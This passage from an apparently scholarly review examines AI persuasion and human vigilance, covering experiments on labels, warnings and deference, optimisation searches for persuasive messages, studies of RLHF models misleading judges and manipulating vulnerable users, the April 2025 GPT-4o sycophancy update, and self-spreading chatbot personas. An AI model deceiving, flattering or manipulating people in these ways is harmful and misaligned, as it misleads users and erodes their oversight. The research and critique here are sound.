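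The data mostly suggest that people struggle to tell good evidence from bad. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive models were often the least accurate, and in the 2026 contests, a partner's inaccuracy barely affected how much people suspected it of lying. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also cites work by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading AI explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. But people with solid knowledge of a subject do resist falsehoods better, so "truth-blind" is too strong as a general description.

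Stafford's prediction that trust will erode depends on people finding out that they have been misled. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving students an adviser that was always right or always wrong on four questions. On the fifth, it tried to talk them out of the correct answer they had been surest of. Only half of the students found out the right answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who ended up agreeing with the adviser.

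| Adviser's record on four questions | Students who learned the answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers became much more wary of a bad adviser. Without the answers, students trusted it at least as much as a good one (the difference between 38 and 48 percent could be chance). The quiz takers in Liu's study did become warier without being told the answers, probably because many of their questions were easy enough for them to notice when the model was wrong. Trust can therefore erode, as Stafford expects, when people can check claims themselves or when journalists and fact-checkers do it for them. But people may not notice a history of bad advice on an obscure subject.

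His point about hearing from the other side has some experimental support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after watching two AI systems argue for opposite answers than after consulting a single AI that argued for an answer chosen at random. People with mainstream views benefited most, while sceptics mainly became less overconfident. An opponent can point out an error or a missing fact that the listener would not have spotted, which helps against paltering too. Books face this kind of opposition from reviewers and rival authors, but chatbot users get it only if they look for a second opinion.

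### Judging influence where there is no answer key

Some questions, such as whether a country should raise taxes, have no answer key, so researchers can't score a change of mind about them as right or wrong. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging influence on such questions by comparing it with a process most people would accept as fair. They chose the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If conversations with a chatbot move opinion in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some reason to think the influence is beneficial.

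The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting rules, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models about one of these subjects or, as a control, about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade.

Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction in the chatbot conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, even though users rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

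The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbot conversations left it essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than fellow citizens to tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

The benchmark can flag a model that moves opinion away from where informed discussion would take it, but it is much less able to detect manipulation in a direction that deliberation favours. A chatbot that won support for a popular energy policy with invented statistics could score well, because the benchmark compares final opinions without checking the claims that changed them. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reach similar results by a very different route, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls. They tested chatbots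 that had not been instructed to persuade anyone, and the same models might score quite differently with such instructions.

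## How people judge a speaker that is a machine

People who know too little to check a claim have to judge the speaker instead. This judgment, called source vigilance, works reasonably well among humans because fluent and helpful people often know their subject and mean well. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that fluency and helpfulness reveal very little about a language model, but that people respond to them anyway.

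### Cues that cost a machine nothing

Someone who talks fluently about a complicated subject has usually spent time learning it, and someone who helps patiently gives up time to do so. These cues are informative because they normally take a person time to produce. A language model writes fluent, helpful text quickly and easily, whether or not the content is right. Unlike a salesperson on commission, it also has no visible stake in whether the listener believes it.

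Maynard calls a model's fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals". They are honest because the model really has these qualities, but they don't carry the information they would carry in a person. He distinguishes them from cheap signals, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. People discount that claim because they can see that anyone could make it and that the advertiser wants their money. A model's answer looks as if it took effort, responds to the listener's own question and comes with no obvious motive, so people have few of the usual reasons to doubt it. Maynard is writing about assistants that developers design to be useful, but a developer who wanted to manipulate people would have the same advantages.

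*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that source vigilance has nothing real to assess in a language model, so readers imagine a persona and judge that instead. This seems too strong. A model has a developer with commercial interests, an error rate that researchers can measure, and sometimes an operator who has told it what to argue. Readers could use all of this if they knew it, but little of it shows in a conversation.

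Maynard also assumes that people stay vigilant by looking for reasons to doubt, and accept by default whatever gives them none. Mercier, whose evidence on failed propaganda Maynard cites, thinks people reject by default. The hypothesis doesn't need Maynard's assumption if listeners treat fluency and warmth as reasons to trust. Maynard also says that the 2025 British experiments found AI more persuasive than humans, but researchers compared the two only in the 2026 contests.

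### Four mechanisms and how to test them

The first of Maynard's four mechanisms is fluency. People tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process, sometimes even when they already know the correct answer. Researchers could test this by showing people the same AI-written claims with and without hedges and hesitations. If Maynard is right, people should find the version without them more credible, whether or not the claims are accurate.

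The second is warmth and competence in a speaker with nothing at stake. A doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist shows that she knows the limits of her knowledge. Maynard argues that models, by contrast, tend to sound equally confident on subjects where they are reliable and subjects where they are not. The obvious test is to have a model state its limits and see whether users' trust then matches its accuracy more closely.

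People can also ask a model to judge for them whether an argument is sound or a source reliable. Maynard worries that people who do this often will lose the habit of judging for themselves. This third mechanism is the hardest to test because it concerns the effects of long use. In a survey of 666 people, heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but as Maynard acknowledges, less critical people may use AI more. A proper test would randomly assign people to different amounts of AI use over months.

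The last mechanism is flattery, which can result from training that rewards agreement. People watch for flatterers who want something from them. A model that has learned to agree has no ulterior motive, so it may not show the usual signs of one. Researchers could compare how often people notice the same flattery from a model and from a person.

Maynard's general claim is that models fall outside the range for which human vigilance is calibrated. This is harder to test than these predictions, because almost any case of misplaced trust would fit it. But he lists conditions that should weaken the effect, including warnings, high stakes, expertise and clear feedback about errors, and experiments have now examined several of them.

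He also speculates that sophisticated users may be especially vulnerable because they use AI more, trust themselves to catch its mistakes, and are good at justifying what they already believe. The available evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, and knowing the subject gave some protection in the 2026 contests.

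### Arguing less with a machine

Researchers can test how people treat a machine as such by keeping the writer the same and changing only what people believe about it. Comparing AI-written messages with human-written ones cannot show this, because the messages differ too. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI, and others believed they were talking with another participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial view.

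People who thought their partner was an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing strengthens the view a person already holds, because each rebuttal requires another reason for it. Participants enjoyed trying to change a person's mind but saw little point in arguing with a machine, whose position many described as hard-coded.

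Further experiments support this explanation. When Tomaino and his co-author told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. One weakness is that the replies depended on what participants wrote, so people who argued less also received somewhat different replies.

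People may lower their guard with a machine even if they don't find it warm or trustworthy, which differs from the ways past vigilance that Maynard describes. Jones and colleagues found that discussion helped people tell true answers from false ones, so people who only listen to a machine presumably lose some of that benefit and could be worse at spotting falsehoods.

Other experiments suggest that people do see machines as disinterested. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports on four studies by Louise Lu, Adam Duhachek and Zakary Tormala. Participants read a message opposing their position on an issue such as vaccination, and the researchers attributed the same message either to an AI or to a person. Participants were more open to the message and more willing to share it when it was attributed to an AI, because they thought AI was better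 informed, less biased and not trying to persuade them. Greater openness makes people more likely to change their minds, though it doesn't mean they have.

The evidence is mixed on whether people are persuaded differently when they think the speaker is an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers an experiment in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. In a debate experiment that FBK Magazine describes, people who believed their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, but they may have decided it was an AI because it had persuaded them. The subject could explain some of the difference between the results, since few facts can settle an argument about when to exercise, and it may depend more on the wish to win.

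### Labels and warnings

If people trust machines for the wrong reasons, one remedy is to tell them when they are dealing with one. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

Knowing that a message came from an AI seems, by itself, to do little to weaken its effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the rest. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The effect was 1.0 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label,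 a difference indistinguishable from zero (confidence interval −2.9 to 0.8), although nearly everyone believed the AI label. These were one-way messages, so the result is consistent with Tomaino's.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested AI labels in conversation. They had 1,500 British adults each talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies from the 2025 experiments. The chatbot followed the fact-based instructions that had worked best in those experiments. Everyone knew that the conversation came from a campaign for the policy. One group saw nothing more, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

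| What participants saw | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label gave people information they already had, since 98 or 99 percent in every group realised they were talking with an AI. The instructions halved the effect. People who saw them reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, which fits Tomaino's account of resistance, although they answered these questions only after giving their final opinions. Leaving early does not explain the smaller effect, since they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

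This result is some of the best evidence that source vigilance can work against a machine when people learn its purpose. But half of the chatbot's effect remained even after people read that it had instructions to hide that purpose. The experiment also did not separate true claims from false ones, so the warning may have made people equally resistant to both. Such a disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that it should be binding and open to audit. They also warn that the disclosure's effect may weaken as people get used to it.

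Warnings about flattery have been less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict in their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a stronger version adding that this could harm their relationships. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but people remained about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the conflict.

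In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, warnings seem to have done little to change either how people saw a flattering AI or how much it influenced them. Trust and perceived objectivity fell by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Their conclusion that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence is stronger than these results justify. People also have less reason to argue with a chatbot that takes their side.

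People can rate AI poorly and still be influenced a good deal by it. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which participants rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, yet were just as willing to use its advice. Opinion surveys about trust in AI may therefore be a poor measure of how far people follow it.

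Most conversations with chatbots are also not part of a persuasion campaign, so there is none to disclose. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday requests for information and advice and searched five models' replies for persuasive techniques. All but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one, compared with 63 percent of popular human answers to the same questions on Reddit. The count is generous because it includes appeals to logic, which good advice often needs. Still, it suggests that ordinary help and deliberate persuasion use much the same techniques, so people can't reliably judge a reply's purpose from its style.

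### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

A vigilant person can also decline to form an opinion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

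In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6 percent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In the second study, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and people with AI rated theirs at 76, even though those with AI got far fewer answers right.

Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows the results of the third study, in which every question came with a reminder of these payments. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

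| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Paying people for accuracy restored some of their caution. They asked the AI for help on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, declined more often and got more answers right. But they were still far less cautious than people without AI. At these rates, someone with access to the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it. Larger sums might have made people more careful. In the last study, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the results were much the same.

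Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right about films has good reason to expect it to be right again. The results are still troubling, because people gave fewer correct answers with AI than without it, so some must have abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own. The experiments do not show whether this effect is specific to machines, because they included no group with a confident human adviser or a misleading web page. People might have stopped answering "I don't know" just as readily with those.

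### Deference has limits

People cannot look up the right answer to a moral question, so how they treat a machine's reasons matters more. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies with everyday moral dilemmas. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but found both equally persuasive. In the second, participants talked with a real model, and how much it persuaded them did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they judged it.

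The third study varied the reasons the model gave for its recommendation. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving no reasons, but patently absurd ones may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues infer that users judge each reply separately and follow it if it seems good enough.

That is a weak form of content vigilance, since people reject nonsense but give no extra weight to a good argument. It fits badly with Mercier's view that arguments produce the largest changes of mind, and with the finding of Jones and colleagues that a conversation persuades far better than a bare answer. The kind of question may explain the difference. Many people already have some sense of what to do about an everyday dilemma, so a recommendation may be enough to settle it for them, whereas a surprising answer to a physics problem needs an explanation.

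Some people may reject nonsense more readily than others. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave 99 Polish students one of three AI-written dialogues about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one contained plausible pseudo-science, such as the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one was entirely made up. Students rated the accurate dialogue 5.3 out of 7 for credibility, and the other two 3.7 and 3.4.

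Students with more intellectual humility, meaning awareness that their own views may be wrong, gave lower ratings to both pseudo-scientific dialogues (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46). Humility was unrelated to their ratings of the accurate dialogue (−0.04) and to whether they realised that an AI was involved. This suggests that people can filter what a machine tells them without recognising it as a machine. But each group had only 33 students, and the confidence intervals for the three correlations overlap widely, so the study cannot establish that humility is linked to lower ratings only for pseudo-science. The students also read a conversation between others, which is easier to judge calmly than one in which a chatbot answers their own objections.

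### Learning to doubt a machine

Maynard points out that people learned much of their scepticism. Their distrust of advertising, for example, developed over the twentieth century. He thinks they could learn to doubt AI in the same way if they could notice its errors and trace them to the AI.

Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can learn how far to trust an adviser within minutes if someone tells them the right answers. In the first experiment, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56 percent of the students who disagreed with it on the first question and 35 percent on the fourth. People seem to learn more from a machine's record than from a person's. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of people on the last question if it had been right every time, and 55 percent if it had been right only half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45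 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The learning was incomplete. In the first experiment, 61 percent of the students still accepted the adviser's answer to a final question they had been unsure about, even though the adviser had just been wrong four times. They also could not tell why it had been wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated mistakes at 5.7 as an explanation and instructions to mislead them at 5.9, although the second explanation was the true one. Someone who attributes a persuader's falsehoods to honest error will probably check its facts more carefully but may not ask whose interests it serves.

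Students' trust began high, and in the second experiment, where they never learned the answers, it stayed high whatever the adviser's record. Outside the laboratory, the amount of feedback depends on the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe finds out the same evening whether it works. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial, dietary or career advice often arrive late and have many other causes, so people can't easily trace a failure to the chatbot. Political and historical questions may never get a decisive answer. Advertisements are easier to judge, because buyers can compare a product with what the seller promised and know that the seller wants their money.

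Feedback can also teach people to trust too much. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been right four times then argued for a false answer to a question students were unsure about, and it convinced 96 percent of them. That group had only 24 students, but the risk is general. If a chatbot is right about nearly everything its users can check, they have good reason to believe it on the rest. A persuader that misled them only on matters they could not check would keep its good record.

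## What training against human responses can find

People learn from feedback how far to trust an adviser, and persuaders can use feedback too. A skilled speaker notices which arguments work, over a career of perhaps ten thousand conversations. A developer can run the same kind of learning as a systematic search:

1. Generate many candidate messages.
2. Score each one by how people respond to it, or by how a model predicts they will respond.
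3. Keep the messages with the highest scores.
4. Generate new candidates that resemble the winners, and repeat.

The developer does not need to know why a message works, so the search could find weaknesses in human judgement that no speaker has ever noticed. This could happen only if such weaknesses exist and some candidate messages happen to exploit them.

### How much selection can gain

A worked example shows what the first three steps can achieve. Suppose the true effects of candidate messages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2 pp. That is about the spread that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found in the effects of advertisements on voting intention. Suppose also that the scores are imperfect and correlate 0.5 with the true effects. The message with the highest score then beats a randomly chosen one, on average, by

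gain = correlation × standard deviation × E(n)

Here E(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Candidates | Gain if scores correlate 0.5 with true effects | Gain if scores are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 pp | 3.1 pp |
| 100 | 2.5 pp | 5.0 pp |
| 10,000 | 3.9 pp | 7.7 pp |

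The gains flatten as candidates are added because extreme values are rare in a normal distribution. About one message in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 740 is more than three above, and one in 32,000 is more than four above. Scoring the messages more accurately helps more than adding candidates. With perfect scores, 10 candidates would produce the same gain as about 500 with the imperfect scores. In the 2025 British experiments, a reward model that chose among 12 or 20 replies at each turn added 2.3 pp for open models, roughly the gain expected from this arithmetic.

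The fourth step could add much more. If ten variations on the first winner differed as widely as the original ten candidates did, a second round would gain another 1.5 pp. Ten such rounds would gain 15 pp from only 100 candidates. Real gains would probably be smaller, because variations on a good message tend to resemble it and a scorer becomes less reliable as messages grow less like those it was trained on.

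All of this assumes a normal distribution, and an undiscovered weakness would break that assumption. Suppose one message in 5,000 exploits a quirk of human judgement and moves people by 20 percentage points. Under a normal distribution, such a message would be ten standard deviations above the mean and would almost never occur. An experiment on 100 randomly chosen messages would have only a 2 percent chance of including one, and without one its results would look normally distributed. A search through 10,000 candidates would have an 86 percent chance of including one. Scores based on people's responses would then usually rank that message first, but a reward model trained only on ordinary messages might not score it highly.

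### Steering simple choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for weaknesses of this kind in tasks much simpler than conversation. Training a program directly on people would have taken far too many trials, so they first recorded how people normally did each task and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards a chosen result. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

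In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and earned one cent, shown as a smiley face, when their choice paid. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to make each square pay exactly 25 times, so neither was better overall. Even so, 157 people chose the square the adversary was steering them toward 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference. The adversary mostly assigned that square's rewards to turns when the person was likely to choose it, and assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to see them.

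In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, much rarer one. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only the timing of the rare shape. It used a schedule prepared in advance, without seeing how anyone responded.

The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Confidence tricksters do much the same, but the adversary learned the method only from the numbers. A second version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, reduced the gap between them, so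 the same technique can also be used to make outcomes fairer.

These attacks depended on an accurate imitation of the people they targeted. In the first task, an adversary trained on the imitation got it to choose the target square 76 percent of the time, while one trained against a standard learning algorithm got it to do so only 58 percent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary may push people into situations missing from the original data, where the imitation predicts their behaviour badly.

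The tasks differ greatly from conversation. The adversary in the first task had four options at each step, while a persuader can choose from a practically unlimited number of sentences. Participants in the first two experiments had no claims to check and little reason to suspect an opponent, so those experiments tested attention and learning from rewards more than epistemic vigilance. The investment game comes closer to testing vigilance, because people had to judge whether a partner would treat them well.

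Researchers can also search for weaknesses in an image-recognition program by testing which small changes to a picture's pixels make the program misidentify it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that these changes also shift how people classify the pictures, though far less. A weakness found in a machine can therefore carry over to people to some degree, even when the search uses no human responses.

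Researchers dispute how far people and machines agree about such pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined whether earlier estimates of agreement depended on the answers people were given to choose from. A program had labelled one picture containing an orange curve as a volcano. People might pick "volcano" from a list only because nothing else on it is orange, so the researchers offered alternatives with similar features, such as a lighter and a table lamp. In any case, a slight shift in what a picture looks like is very different from a change of belief, which a person can reconsider and discuss with others.

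### Training language models to persuade

The closest commercial equivalent to this search comes from advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text. Advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta knew which versions people clicked on more often. The researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write text that scored well. In simplified form, training maximised

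reward − β × (departure from the original model) − α × length

where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much. The other penalty keeps the model's writing fairly close to its original style, which also limits how far training can search for unusual messages.

Over ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. The trained model raised the share of viewers who clicked from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, a relative increase of 6.7 percent (confidence interval roughly 1 to 13 percent). Advertisers with the trained model also used 18.5 percent more versions of their text. Facebook favours the versions that perform best, so part of the improvement may have come from having more versions to choose from.

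This is good evidence that training a model on human behaviour can help it change human behaviour outside the laboratory. But the gain was small, and people can click on an advertisement without believing it. Jiang and colleagues note that the model learned from a single batch of past data, and they suggest feeding the results of its own advertisements back into training so that it could try new kinds of text and learn from the response.

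Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured attitudes instead of clicks. They started with a small Llama model that sometimes refused to write persuasive text, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained one version to imitate persuasive arguments. They gave another version further training, called preference optimisation, which used pairs of arguments to teach it to favour the kind that had changed people's minds more. The 835 American participants read either neutral texts or texts on ten political issues written by one of these models or GPT-4.

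Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone. Preference optimisation added another 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with about 175 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.2. Both training stages also used the same set of arguments, so the model had little new to learn in the second.

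The 2025 British experiments found the opposite, with almost no gain from imitation and a clear gain from the reward model. The results may differ because the conspiracy-trained model wrote poor arguments, so good examples could improve it more. The 2026 study also warrants caution because Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister it, and because GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral ones did, which is hard to reconcile with most other research.

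Because human participants are slow and expensive, many researchers train persuaders on simulated listeners. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to persuade another Llama model, then tested it on two models it had not trained against. The table shows how far the listeners' views moved, on a scale from 1 to 7, in three-round conversations.

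| Simulated listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The persuader also improved against unfamiliar listeners, so it had not merely found a fault in one listener. But the choice of listener affected the results far more than the training did. The untrained persuader moved Mistral six times as far as it moved Llama, so it is hard to say which of them, if either, resembles a person. The study's 45 human participants only judged whether the simulated listener's reactions seemed reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade them.

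Simulated listeners have other known faults. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) at first told its simulated listeners to resist persuasion, but dropped the instruction because their replies became biased and repetitive. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) warns that simulated users can drift from their assigned behaviour and react strongly to the wording of their instructions. A persuader trained on such listeners may learn to exploit faults that people do not share. None of these studies trained a model through many rounds of reinforcement learning on people's responses in conversation, which would be the most direct test of what such training can find.

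### Learning to please the person who scores

A developer can also select for persuasion without intending to. Companies commonly train chatbots on human ratings, using a reward model that predicts which answers people will approve of. People may approve of a wrong answer because it looks right, so this training also rewards answers for seeming correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes errors harder to spot. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question about a long text and ten for each computer program. People approved more of the answers after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent. The model learned to defend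 wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the training code, which they argue made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They found no evidence for the original claim when they corrected one of the experiments, but they did not repeat the tests with people. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* concludes that the risk remains plausible but the reported effects are probably much too large. This criticism weakens the case that ordinary training produces misleading models. It does less to undermine the finding about human judges, who accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, regardless of how it had come to write them.

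Carroll had co-led a study that warned of a similar danger, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was producing harmful replies that these users rewarded. For example, it told users a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and encouraged those who said they wanted to use drugs to do so.

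In one set of conversations, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and abusive language. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

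These users were easy to spot in the simulation because the researchers gave them descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such descriptions, though a long chat history may reveal as much. Such targeting would also be hard to detect in ordinary persuasion experiments, because moving 2 percent of people by 30 percentage points changes the average by only 0.6 percentage points.

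### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this problem in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

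The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of a user, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

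User approval helped shape the model during training and then helped it through testing, because the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results and had no specific test for flattery before release.

This episode is mixed evidence about vigilance. Overall, users rewarded a model that flattered them, as we would expect if, as Maynard argues, people tend not to notice flattery without an obvious motive. Yet some testers sensed a problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its release, partly because of user feedback. The change was sudden and large, and people could compare the new version with one they knew. If a model became slightly more flattering with each update, the change would be much harder to notice.

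### Reports of delusions

Some people have reported far more serious harm, including delusions that developed or worsened during long conversations with chatbots. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* passes on anecdotes from a Reddit discussion of "ChatGPT induced psychosis", and its author wants to know how often this happens. Such reports can show that a chatbot agreed with someone's delusions but not that it caused them, because among hundreds of millions of users, many would become delusional in any year without a chatbot. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to compare similar people who used chatbots more and less, or at least check whether symptoms followed changes in the model.

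Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over these harms allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and, in some cases, suicide. Their allegations do not establish how often such harm occurs or what caused it.

### Personas that users helped to spread

Selection for what people respond to may not need a developer. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas that seemed to spread with their users' help. Lopez looked by hand through hundreds of accounts or more, mainly on Reddit, and found many people who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Their users posted these texts, founded forums for them and campaigned for AI rights.

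Users also shared "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that preserve a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, and they worked about half the time. If people copy the seeds that work and ignore the rest, this amounts to a developer's process of generating, testing and keeping. It also resembles Enquist and colleagues' model, in which unfamiliar signals that happen to work become more common without anyone designing them.

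The timing makes it harder to link these cases to the flattering update. Lopez found almost none before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, more than three weeks before that update. She suspects an earlier update, released on 27 March. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also the most persuasive model in the British experiments, but no evidence connects the two findings.

Her account documents that these posts and prompts existed and were strikingly similar. It cannot show how common the behaviour was, because she went looking for it and mostly saw what users chose to publish. She also had no comparison group, so she cannot confirm her impression that heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible. She stresses that psychosis was the exception and that many cases seemed fairly harmless, though she thinks most of the personas reinforced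 false beliefs.

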